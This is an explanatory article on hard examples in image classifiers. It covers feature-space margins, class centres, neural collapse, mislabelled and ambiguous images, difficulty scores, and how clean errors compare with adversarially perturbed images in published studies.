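# Hard examples near class centres in feature space and their effect on robustness evaluations

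## What are feature space, class centres, margins and hard examples?

An image classifier gives an image one label from a fixed list, such as cat, ship or truck. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from labelled training images. Even a good classifier has hard examples, which are ordinary, unaltered images that it gets wrong, gets right only narrowly, or learns only late in training. Robustness evaluations measure how often the classifier's answers stay the same when someone makes small changes to an image to cause an error. The test images in these evaluations include hard examples, so ordinary mistakes and deliberately caused ones can end up in the same score or picture, and telling them apart takes some geometry.

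### From an image to a predicted class

A digital image is a long list of numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. The network passes this list through a stack of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The layer just before the last produces the feature vector, z, and feature space is the space of all such vectors. The last layer then multiplies z by a matrix W and adds a vector b, which gives one score for each class:

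scores = Wz + b

The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Most classifiers also convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which keeps them in the same order and so doesn't change the prediction.

Where does one class end and another begin? Write w_i for the row of W that belongs to class i. Classes i and j tie wherever

(w_i − w_j)·z + (b_i − b_j) = 0

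This is a linear equation in z. Its solutions form a straight line if z has two coordinates, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane (the equivalent in higher dimensions) if it has hundreds. The boundary between any two classes is therefore flat in feature space. *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and uses it to build a training method. In pixel space the boundary can be highly curved, because the earlier layers that turn pixels into z are nonlinear. Distances to the boundary are therefore easy to compute in feature space and very hard to compute in pixel space.

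### Class centres

The simplest class centre is the mean feature vector of the class's training images. Some methods instead use a point that their designers fix in advance or that the network learns. How the centre is defined can matter for hard examples. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a robustness measure based on features, averages over the images that the model assigns to a class, whatever their true label, so a cat image misclassified as a dog contributes to the dog centre.

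"Near a class centre" can mean near the centre of the image's own class or of a wrong one, and the distinction matters a great deal for hard examples.

Ordinary training doesn't force features to gather round a centre. Nguyen and colleagues point out that many different feature vectors can produce identical outputs, because softmax gives the same probabilities if every score rises by the same amount. Two images of one class can therefore get the same confident answer and still lie far apart. In practice, though, features do cluster when training continues long after the network has fitted all its training images. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) documents how the features of each class shrink towards their mean, the class means settle at equal lengths and equal angles from one another, and each w_i lines up with the mean of its own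 class.

At that point the classifier picks the class with the nearest centre. The squared distance from z to a centre μ is |z|² − 2μ·z + |μ|². The first term is the same for every class, and so is the last if the centres have equal length (measured from their common average), so the nearest centre is the one with the largest μ·z. Since w lines up with μ, that class also has the highest score. The share of test images on which the network disagreed with the nearest-centre rule fell towards zero as training went on.

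The rule is an idealisation. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) states it for balanced data, where every class has the same number of images, and discusses practical obstacles to reaching full collapse. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) say that an image's remaining deviation from its class mean is what holds information about how close the image is to a boundary.

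### Two margins, and two kinds of error

The feature margin is the signed distance in feature space from an image to the decision boundary. For an image whose true class is y, facing a rival class j, it is

[(w_y − w_j)·z + (b_y − b_j)] / ‖w_y − w_j‖

When there are several rival classes, the margin is the smallest of the values computed against them. In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018), the margin is positive if the model classifies the image correctly and negative if it misclassifies it. Ngnawé and colleagues instead measure from whichever class the model predicts, so their margins are never negative, and an image far inside a wrong class's region gets a large positive value. Anyone comparing papers needs to check which convention each one uses and in which space it measures the margin. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep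 neural networks* (2024) criticizes the use of "margin" without qualification for gaps between output scores, distances among inputs and distances in hidden layers.

Feature margins have no natural unit. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In these networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten can make the distances at that layer ten times larger without changing any predictions. A margin of 3 can therefore only be judged large or small by comparing it with other margins in the same model.

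The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the image itself that alters the model's decision. Researchers often measure size by the largest change to any one colour value, and a common limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on a scale of 255. Computing the exact input margin of a deep network is intractable, so researchers run an attack, a procedure that searches for a nearby image with a different prediction, and take the distance to the closest one it finds. That distance is an upper bound on the true margin, since a better search might find a closer image.

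The input margin concerns the model's current decision, whether or not that decision is correct. A misclassified image can therefore have a large input margin, in which case the wrong answer is very stable.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image that they had changed almost imperceptibly so that a network misclassified it. They reported finding one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. An ordinary photograph that a classifier gets wrong is a clean error. Meng (2017), in *MagNet*, formally defines an adversarial example as one that fools the classifier and is artificial. Natural images that the classifier gets wrong are test errors, a sign that it generalises poorly. The distinction depends on how the image was produced, not on where its features lie.

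### How a small change in pixels becomes a large change in features

The two margins differ because features can change much more than pixels do. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple argument for this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their argument considers a single unit that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel value shifts by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the shifts push the sum the same way. The total changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight.

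With n = 3,072, ε = 8/255 and an illustrative m of 0.1, the sum moves by about 9.6. If the signs of the shifts were random, they would mostly cancel, and the typical movement would be about 0.17 with weights all of that size. Each pixel changes by the same amount in both cases, but the attack chooses the signs so that the shifts add up. This is why an attack can move an image's features a long way while the image looks unchanged, even if the image holds up well under random noise.

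Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, applies the same idea to a whole network. It shifts every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises the training loss. On CIFAR-10 images, with ε = 0.1 after preprocessing, it raised one network's error rate to 87%, and the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%. Probabilities that high mean wide gaps between scores, so the misclassified images were well past the boundary.

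A deep network is more than one weighted sum, so the arithmetic above explains how tiny changes can add up but leaves out what happens from layer to layer. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network behaves linearly between an image and its attacked version, and found that the path between them crossed many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction did.

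Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each layer of AlexNet, an early and influential image network, could stretch a difference between two inputs. The limit was 2.75 times in the first layer, 10 times in the second, and between about 3 and 11 times in each of the next five. Multiplying these limits gives an upper bound of roughly 198,000 times for the seven layers up to the feature vector, leaving aside the pooling and normalisation steps in between. A bound this large doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small enough one would rule them out.

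In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) tracked pairs of images, one clean and one altered, through the layers of 12 combinations of dataset and model. In about 88% of the attacked pairs, the difference grew at one or more steps by a larger factor than harmless alterations normally produce. The same happened in about 4% of pairs with harmless alterations, a figure that is low partly because those alterations set the reference range. On average, the largest jump between two layers accounted for about 70% of the total growth in attacked pairs.

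Ngnawé and colleagues compared input margins with feature margins in 32 robustly trained models, which are trained to keep their decisions stable under small input changes. They estimated input margins with an attack and used the gap between the two highest scores as a stand-in for the feature margin. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. Thirty of the models scored between 0.68 and 0.85, and the other two scored 0.43 and 0.28. A tau of 0.85 means that the two margins put about 92% of pairs of images in the same order. At 0.28 the figure is 64%, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers doubt that input margins mean much for fragile models, in which an attack can change the predicted class of every image. In such a model, an image can be well inside its own class's region of feature space and still be easy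 to attack.

### Ten images

In a made-up example with two classes and two feature coordinates, class A has its centre at (4, 0) and class B at (−4, 0). Both centres are fixed beforehand from training images, and each image is assigned to the class with the nearest centre. The boundary is then the vertical line x = 0, where x is the first coordinate. In the formula, w_A = (4, 0), w_B = (−4, 0) and b = 0. The difference between the scores is 8x and the length of w_A − w_B is 8, so the feature margin of an image labelled A is x, which is zero on the boundary.

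Now take ten unaltered test images, all labelled A.

| Images | Features | Feature margin | Distance to A's centre | Distance to B's centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight typical images | (3.8, 0.3) | 3.8 | 0.36 | 7.81 |
| One borderline example | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.3 | 3.70 | 4.30 |
| One confident clean error | (−3.7, 0.2) | −3.7 | 7.70 | 0.36 |

The borderline example is a hard example whose features lie close to the boundary between the classes. The model classifies it correctly, but a shift of just over 0.3 in feature space would make it misclassify the example. The table doesn't show how large a change in pixels would produce that shift.

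The last image is a clean error, meaning that the model misclassifies it without any attack. The model does so confidently because the image's features lie well inside the region of the wrong class, B. They are 0.36 from B's centre, exactly as close as the features of the eight typical images are to A's, so judged by its features alone, the image is typical of B. The photograph may be unusual, or its label may be wrong.

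A hard example that the network learned only late in training, but whose features ended up close to its own class's centre, would look just like the typical eight in the table.

An attack could also have produced a point at (−3.7, 0.2). *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) describes an experiment by Sabour, Cao and colleagues, who altered an image within a tight limit until its features closely matched those of a chosen image from another class. The altered image looked like an ordinary member of that class in feature space, and the network nearly always labelled it as one. So when an image labelled A is beside B's centre, its position doesn't show whether an attack moved it there or it was there from the start.

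## Why are some unperturbed examples hard for a classifier?

An unaltered photograph labelled A can have features near the centre of class B because its label is wrong and it shows a B. It might instead show an A that people also struggle to tell from a B, an unusual kind of A that is rare in the training images, or a typical A in surroundings where the network has mostly seen Bs. The network gives the same wrong answer in every case, so researchers need evidence from outside the network to find the cause. Most of that evidence comes from people who re-examine the images.

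### Wrong labels

The standard large test of image classifiers is the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators review the whole set and mark every object that stood out at first glance and belonged to one of the classes. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any of the classes. One photograph of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", so a classifier that correctly answers "suspension bridge" is marked wrong.

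Guo (*Hard or Mislabeled?*, 2026) used the new labels to work out how much apparent difficulty is really label error. Guo found that 66 classifiers all got the same 1,892 of the 50,000 images wrong. The annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these, and 61% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set by Guo's count. Another 26% had a correct label but showed objects from several classes. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object.

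Label errors accumulate like this because better classifiers get more of the correctly labelled images right but usually still fail on the wrongly labelled ones. Guo's figures imply that no model predicted the given label for about a fifth of all wrongly labelled images, compared with fewer than 2% of correctly labelled ones. Among the failures of a single classifier, ResNet-50 (a widely used network from 2015), 28% had wrong labels.

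The same thing happens on CIFAR-10, which has much cleaner labels. Only 0.8% of its test labels differ from the answer most people give. But when Guo kept only the images that the strictest combinations of strong classifiers got wrong, 13 to 36 images remained, and about half of them were mislabelled.

People don't fully agree on which labels are wrong, either. An earlier relabelling of ImageNet matches the new one for 86% of images on whether the original label is right. Under the earlier relabelling, 69% of the 1,892 failures have wrong labels.

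### Ambiguous images and overlapping classes

A label can be correct and still be only one of several good answers. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) calls this a missing-label error, to distinguish it from a wrong label. According to Volkov and colleagues, a third of the ImageNet validation images show objects from more than one class. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone, all of which are ImageNet classes. The original label often came from the search term used to find the picture, so it may not name the most prominent object.

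Some ImageNet classes overlap in meaning, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", and training cannot teach a network a visible difference between them. Other classes are distinct species that non-experts can hardly tell apart in photographs, such as the Saharan horned viper and the sidewinder, both desert snakes. The annotators identified the snake in one such image only by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

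In other cases the image doesn't contain enough information. CIFAR-10 photographs are so small that people sometimes disagree about what they show. A companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, records about 50 people's answers for each of the 10,000 test images, so researchers can measure an image's ambiguity by how much the answers vary.

### Rare members of a class

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the idea that many hard images belong to rare subtypes, with perhaps only one similar image in the training set. They looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class where leaving out the training image lowered the network's chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, they found 1,015 such pairs. These involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774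 of those depended on just one training image.

They then retrained the network without the training images in those pairs. Accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell by about 2.5 points, and nearly all of that loss came from these 888 images. The test images became hard when the training images most similar to them were removed, even though the test images and their labels had not changed.

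Some of the effect comes from how people collected the data. The most strongly linked pairs were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from one series. But more than 80% of the pairs had weaker links, and most of those showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

### Misleading context and "natural adversarial examples"

A network learns to associate a label with the whole image, including whatever tends to appear around the object. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that treats open sea as a sign of a shark and so may fail on a shark lying on sand.

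Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A, the best-known collection of such failures, from ordinary photographs on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019). They ran two ResNet-50 classifiers on ten crops of each photograph and discarded the photograph if any crop was classified correctly or if either classifier gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear and selected clear pictures of a single object by hand. Of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs they started with, 8,925 remained after the classifier filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 after the selection by hand.

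The finished dataset has 7,500 images from 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues left out overlapping classes, such as "bee" and "honeycomb", and near-identical dog breeds, so that the remaining mistakes would be glaring. The network DenseNet-121 classified about 2% of the images correctly, although ordinary classifiers of the time scored 90% or more on standard images from the same classes. They estimated human accuracy at about 90%. The 2% figure is now historical and comes from an old network, but it shows that images can be much harder for a model than for people.

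After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, the researchers reported that the networks seemed to associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a similar case on CIFAR-10, where a network mistook an aircraft's vapour trail for a bird's neck or leg. These explanations are plausible, but they rest on inspecting images and on heatmaps of the regions that influenced a prediction. A stronger test would put the same object in front of different backgrounds. Some networks also made errors on ImageNet-A that didn't involve context, such as confusing thin radiating lines with harvestmen, which are long-legged relatives of spiders.

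Wrong labels account for only a small part of the dataset. Guo's annotator, who saw no model's output, was able to judge 140 images and found wrong labels on 10% of them, about the same rate as in ImageNet as a whole. The annotator marked another 60 as unclear, so the true share could be anywhere from 7% to 37%.

The images in ImageNet-A are unmodified photographs. They are called "natural adversarial examples" because the researchers selected images that a particular classifier got wrong. Every image in the dataset is therefore a clean error of the ResNet-50s used for filtering, but another network may classify it correctly.

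Some formal definitions of adversarial examples also cover unperturbed images that the classifier gets wrong. Collins and colleagues define a constrained adversarial sample as a natural image x plus a change δ of size at most ε, where the classifier gets x + δ wrong. They define a natural adversarial sample as a natural image that the classifier gets wrong, which they say is more commonly known as a test-time error. Since δ can be zero, every natural adversarial sample is also a constrained one. A classifier that gets 10% of its test images wrong would then have adversarial examples at 10% of them without any attack. Under Meng's definition, which requires an artificial image, none of those test images would count as adversarial examples.

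### Four measures of difficulty

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, count how often a network forgets each training image. This count ranks images by difficulty without identifying why each one is hard. Each time training returns to an image, they record a 1 if the network's current prediction is right and a 0 if it is wrong. A forgetting event is a drop from 1 to 0, so the record 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 contains two. When ranking images, they treat one that the network never learns as forgotten infinitely often.

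On MNIST, a simple dataset of handwritten digits, 91.7% of the training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs, compared with 31.3% on CIFAR-10. When the researchers randomly changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the images with changed labels were forgotten the most, and each had at least one forgetting event during training.

The EL2N score, from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, measures the size of the network's error after only a few passes through the training data:

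EL2N(x, y) = E ‖p(x) − y‖₂

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities at that stage of training, and y is a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. The double bars denote straight-line length, and E denotes an average over separately trained networks (ten in this study). With three classes and the first as the label, probabilities of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) give an error of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), which has length 0.37. An even split between the first two classes gives 0.71. A confident mistake, (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), gives 1.38, close to the maximum of 1.41. The score therefore ranks confident mistakes above images whose probability is split evenly between the label and another class.

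Paul and colleagues originally reported that a related score, based on the size of the training gradient, worked even before training began. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) confirmed most of their results but not that one, which Paul and colleagues withdrew after learning of a software bug. A network evidently needs some training before its errors are a useful guide to which images are hard.

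Feldman and Zhang's memorisation score compares networks that trained on an image with networks that didn't:

mem(x) = Pr[correct on x, trained with x] − Pr[correct on x, trained without x]

If 95% of networks classify an image correctly after training on it and 20% do so without training on it, its score is the difference, 0.75. The label of such an image is hard to predict from the rest of the dataset, so the network has to learn it individually. Retraining many times for every image would take millions of runs, so Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images. Every image was therefore in the training sets of some networks but not others. About 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more.

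*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) measures an image's difficulty by its prediction depth in a trained network. At each layer, a simple classifier labels the image by a vote among the training images with the most similar features. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which this vote always matches the network's final answer. Harder images have greater prediction depths. The method works for both training images and images the network hasn't seen.

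### Where the measures disagree

Paul and colleagues found that the gradient score and the forgetting count rank examples similarly, provided the gradient score is averaged over several networks. EL2N approximates the gradient score. But Toneva and colleagues report a rank correlation of only 0.56 between how late a network first classifies an image correctly and how often it forgets that image, so these are different properties.

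Memorisation differs more, and Feldman and Zhang say that their score isn't directly related to forgetting. An image that the network gets wrong even after training on it has an infinite forgetting count by convention and a high EL2N score, but its memorisation score is zero because both probabilities in the memorisation formula are zero.

The measures can also disagree about a mislabelled image, such as a clear test photograph of a cat with the label "dog". EL2N compares the prediction with the label, so the better the network recognises the cat, the harder the image appears. Prediction depth for an unseen image doesn't depend on the label, and it can be shallow because the network's prediction settles on "cat" in an early layer.

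A high forgetting or memorisation score also doesn't show why an example is hard. Toneva and colleagues found both unusual images and wrong labels among the most forgotten examples, and the images with the highest memorisation scores in Feldman and Zhang's study were a mixture of atypical, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

An image's difficulty may not show in its final features. Feldman and Zhang tried to save time by training one network on all the CIFAR-100 images, then retraining only its last layer on random subsets. The number of images with memorisation scores above 0.25 fell from 18,099 to 38. The earlier, frozen layers had already learned the unusual images and placed them close to others of their own class, so retraining the last layer required almost no memorisation.

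These experiments scored images that the network could train on, but robustness evaluations use test images. To score test images, researchers can use prediction depth or, as Guo did, count how many separately trained classifiers misclassify each one.

### Are the same images hard for people?

The images that are hard for a model only partly overlap with those that are hard for people. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) compares the time a model used on each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with the time people took to classify them. The rank correlation was 0.30, where 1 would mean the same order. It was still 0.26 after the researchers controlled for how much people disagreed about each image, which suggests that ambiguity explains little of the correlation.

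Models and people can agree more closely on difficulty within a single class. *Emulating Human-like Adaptive Vision for Efficient and Flexible Machine Visual Perception* (2025) reports correlations between a model's estimates of difficulty and people's ratings for six classes, including balloon and ibex. For four of the judges, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. They varied between judges even within one class, from 0.44 to 0.80 for ibex, so there isn't a single human standard for the model to match.

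Models may have more in common with one another than with people. *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* (2026) measured how consistently different vision models represent each image. This consistency depended more on how hard the image was for models than on how easily people could recognise, name or remember it. One measure of difficulty was the image's distance from its class's centre. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), which studies distorted images, points out that a model can match people's accuracy while making different mistakes, so the same images needn't be hard for both.

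### Curves with a known right answer

Researchers can use only human judgement to check whether a photograph is objectively hard to classify. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided this limitation by creating images whose correct labels a program can compute. Each image is a 60 × 60 pixel drawing of a curve, and the task is to say whether the curve crosses itself.

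A list of 1,200 numbers determines each curve in the main experiment. A program turns the list into 100 points, joins them up, checks for a crossing and draws the picture. The space of these lists, called the latent space, belongs to the program that draws the images, so it is separate from the feature space of any classifier. A small step in latent space changes the curve slightly, and the true boundary between the two classes is where such steps create or remove a crossing.

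Kindermans and Staats estimated an image's distance from the true boundary by running an attack in latent space at nine sizes, from 0.01875 to 4.8. The attack used the gradients of a second network, trained on a different family of curves, so that errors in the network under study wouldn't affect the search. They recomputed the correct label after each attempt and took the smallest size at which it changed as the estimated distance. This estimate is an upper bound on the true distance, just as an input margin found by an attack is an upper bound on the true margin.

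A network trained on about 66 million curves, with no repeats, classified 98.75% of 98,304 test images correctly. Of the misclassified samples, 53% lay within 0.01875 of the true boundary, compared with 6% of ordinary samples. Many of the misclassified curves had crossings that are hard for a person to spot.

Together with the error rate of 1.25%, these figures imply that the network misclassified roughly one in ten of the closest images, compared with about one in 160 of the others. Some images are therefore objectively difficult, and this difficulty accounts for about half of the network's clean errors. The other 47% of those errors were on images that were farther away by this estimate.

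These results come from a network trained on almost unlimited data. With only about 33,000 training images, accuracy was 89.35%, and many of the extra mistakes were presumably on curves that would have been easy with more training data.

By contrast, pixel changes that were very hard to see cut accuracy from 98.75% to 12.86%, and the images on which this attack succeeded were about as far from the true boundary as ordinary ones. Almost any curve was vulnerable, however obvious its crossing. An attack restricted to latent space, which could only produce other genuine curves, never reduced accuracy below 94.8%, and its errors tended to be closer to the true boundary than ordinary samples were. Training with random pixel noise raised accuracy under the same pixel attack to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on difficult curves. For the network trained without noise, difficulty therefore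 explained many of the errors on unperturbed images but hardly any of the pixel attack's success.

Nobody can run this experiment directly on photographs, because no program can alter a picture of a cat step by step and identify exactly when it stops being a cat. Researchers can train an image generator to stand in for such a program, but its errors are then hard to separate from the classifier's. Many photographs also have several correct labels; Kindermans and Staats mention an ImageNet picture that prominently shows a dog and a pile of cherries. Their training set was also about 55 times the size of ImageNet's. The nearest substitute is a vote like the one in CIFAR-10H, which measures how much people disagree about an image, but not how much the image would have to change before its correct label changed.

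## Where do hard examples and attacked examples lie in feature space?

A hard example can lie near the boundary between two classes, near the centre of a wrong class, or near the centre of its own class even though the network struggled to learn it. Researchers can compute an image's distance to the boundary exactly, but few have measured how close hard examples come to a class centre. Attacks can move images to some of the same places, but published measurements of where attacked images end up seem to conflict.

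### Hard examples near a boundary

In *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space*, Yousefzadeh (2022) used a network with 64 features to measure the distance from each CIFAR-10 test image to the nearest decision boundary and to the convex hull of the training set. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of the training images' feature vectors, so an image far from it is unlike anything in the training data. The hull covers all ten classes together, so an image can be close to it without being close to any class centre.

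Of the test images, 78.3% were closer to the hull than to the nearest boundary. A typical cat photograph was 0.51 from the hull and 2.55 from the nearest boundary, while a photograph of a bird between parallel wires was 2.14 from the hull and only 0.37 from a boundary. When Yousefzadeh edited out the wires, the image's features moved by 5.21, its distance to the boundary rose to 1.23, and its distance to the hull fell to 0.61. This is only one image, but it is direct evidence that unusual surroundings can put an image near a boundary.

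Yousefzadeh used the two distances to decide which images to call ambiguous, so the ambiguous images were unsurprisingly near a boundary. Independent support comes from earlier experiments, in which people had also found most of these images ambiguous. Kindermans and Staats also found many errors close to a boundary, but they measured distance in the latent space of their drawing program, so their result doesn't show where the errors lie in the classifier's feature space.

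An image with a small average margin isn't always hard, because difficulty also depends on how much the margin varies between training runs. A proposition in *Understanding Difficulty-based Sample Weighting with a Universal Difficulty Measure* (2023) links a smaller average margin to a higher error rate only when comparing images whose margins vary by the same amount. Suppose one image's margin averages 0.5 over many training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another's averages 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If the margins follow a bell curve, the networks almost never misclassify the first image but misclassify the second about 16% of the time, even though the second is farther from the boundary on average.

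### Clean errors near the centre of a wrong class

Neural collapse, the tendency of features to gather at their class means late in training, might seem to show where misclassified images go. Researchers measure it by comparing the spread within classes to the spread between class means:

NC1 = (1/K) · trace(Σ_W Σ_B†)

Here K is the number of classes, Σ_W is the covariance of features around their own class means, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around their common average. The dagger marks a pseudo-inverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of dividing. For two classes centred at 4 and −4 on a line, each with variance 1, NC1 is ½ × 1/16, or about 0.03.

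In *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023), the logarithm of NC1 after 1,000 passes through the training data was near −10 for every combination of network and dataset except one, which reached about −6. If these are natural logarithms, −10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04 around each centre in the example above.

These figures are for training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways test images might collapse. In strong test collapse, the test images of each class gather at that class's mean. A network with any clean errors can't fully reach this state, since all the test cats would have the same features and so the same label. In weak test collapse, test images gather at a few points, but not necessarily at the point for their own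 class, so every clean error could sit exactly at the centre of a wrong class.

Neither kind of collapse occurred in the test images in the experiments, although the training images collapsed in many settings. Larger training sets brought the test images closer to collapse but left the training images farther from it. Test images therefore stay somewhat scattered, and misclassified clean images can lie at any depth inside a wrong class's region.

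The nearest-centre rule only slightly narrows down where clean errors lie. The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) states the rule for new images too, and to the extent that it holds, a clean error is nearer to a wrong class's centre than to its own. But it can still be far from the wrong class's centre. In the earlier example with centres at 4 and −4, an image of class A at −0.3 is a clean error, and it is 3.7 from the centre of B.

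None of these studies measured how far clean errors lie from the centre of the predicted class. The strongest reason to expect some of these errors to lie close to that centre is that some images are mislabelled. A good network should place a clear photograph of a dog among the dogs even if its label is "cat".

Ideal collapse also can't explain which classes a network confuses, because, as *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) points out, the ideal arrangement is symmetric and favours no particular pair of classes. Real images are less evenly placed. The cat photograph that Yousefzadeh examined, for example, was 2.55 from the boundary with birds, 2.63 from the boundary with dogs and 3.85 from the boundary with trucks.

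The feature vector of a misclassified image may still contain the details that make the image a member of its own class. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers*, trained an image generator to redraw ImageNet photographs from a classifier's scores alone. The scores are Wz + b, so any detail the generator recovers from them must also be present in the feature vector z. Judged by eye, the generator redrew misclassified images about as faithfully as correctly classified ones. Teterwak and colleagues concluded that the features were sound and that the errors came from badly placed boundaries.

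A follow-up test in the same paper weakens that conclusion somewhat. When given the redrawn pictures, a robustly trained classifier repeated its answer for the original image in 54% of cases where that answer was correct, but in only 35% where it was wrong. The redrawn versions of misclassified images had evidently lost something that mattered to the classifier. Still, a feature vector can hold plenty of visual detail while lying on the wrong side of a decision boundary, so its position alone doesn't show that the network got every part of the image wrong.

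### Hard examples near their own class's centre

Collapse on the training data can explain why a hard example ends up near its class's centre. If training continues for long enough, the features of every training image approach the mean of its labelled class, even if the network learned that image last. A mislabelled image would also move towards the centre of its labelled class.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding*, looked for hard images of this kind while testing software that removes suspicious images from a training set. They corrupted 5%, 10%, 20% or 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images, giving most of these a random wrong label and replacing the rest with composite pictures. They called every other image clean, including any that CIFAR-10 had already mislabelled.

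A "hard-clean" image was a clean image that ranked among the hardest 10%, 20% or 30% of its labelled class by EL2N error averaged over training. Within this group, Chen and colleagues picked out images whose features were no farther from a centroid than the median for their class.

The cleaning software often removed clean images by mistake. When the hardest 20% counted as hard-clean, they made up 53.3% of these mistakes with 5% of the data corrupted, 73.8% with 10%, 12.0% with 20% and 0.12% with 40%. Those that also passed the distance test never made up more than 14.6% of the mistakes. The hard-clean share depended heavily on the definition. With 5% of the data corrupted, it was 18.2% if only the hardest 10% counted and 81.3% if the hardest 30% did.

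Much of the drop at higher corruption may come from the definition. If the difficulty ranking includes corrupted images, which are usually the hardest to learn, then at 40% corruption the hardest 20% contains almost no clean images.

Chen and colleagues warn that their difficulty measure is closely related to one the cleaning software uses to decide which images to remove. The results therefore show that hard-clean images are over-represented among the software's mistakes when corruption is low, but not that difficulty caused those mistakes. The 14.6% is a share of wrongly removed images, so it doesn't measure how common hard-clean images are in the whole dataset.

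Another problem with the distance test is that some of the images that passed it may be near the centre of the wrong class. The test measured each image's distance to the centroid of its k-means cluster, and k-means groups feature vectors without using their labels. A cat image whose features fell among those of dogs could therefore pass by being close to the dogs' centroid.

The hard, clean images didn't form a separate cluster either. Chen and colleagues had the software divide the data into four groups instead of three, partly to see whether these images would separate from the rest. The four-group version removed about two thirds fewer clean images, but only because it removed fewer images overall. When both versions removed the same number of images, the four-group version had no advantage. The wrongly removed images overlapped with both mislabelled images and clean images that the software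 had kept.

Distance from a class's centre is a poor guide to difficulty in face recognition too, where each class is one person. *NPCFace* (2020) measured how closely training images align with their own class's centre and found that the distributions for correctly classified and misclassified images overlapped throughout training. A cut-off on this measure would therefore not cleanly separate hard images from easy ones. An image can be close to its own centre and still be misclassified if another centre is closer.

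### Hard examples closer to the origin

An image's feature norm is the length of its feature vector z, which is its distance from the origin of feature space. At the origin, Wz is zero, so the scores are the entries of b. If those entries are equal, all the classes tie, whereas at a class centre one class normally scores well above the others. An image near the origin therefore has weak evidence for every class, which makes it more like a borderline example than a typical member of any class.

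*Angular Visual Hardness* (2019) offers an explanation of how training affects the norm. Suppose that two classes have weight vectors of length 1 and no offsets, and that an image's feature vector has a cosine of 0.6 with the correct weight vector and 0.5 with the wrong one. If the feature vector's norm is 10, the scores are 6 and 5, and softmax gives the correct class a probability of 73%. If the norm rises to 50 and the direction stays the same, the scores are 30 and 25, and the probability is 99.3%. Once an easy image's feature vector points the right way, the network can keep lowering the training loss just by making the vector longer.

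When an image's feature vector points the wrong way, lengthening it increases the loss, so the network has to turn the vector instead, which is harder. The paper reports that norms grow during training for hard examples too, but more slowly than for easy ones. If the norms start out similar, hard examples will end up closer to the origin than easy ones, but not necessarily close to it in absolute terms.

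*Contraction Mapping of Feature Norms for Classifier Learning* (2020) bases new training losses on a correlation between an image's quality and its feature norm (its distance from the origin in feature space).

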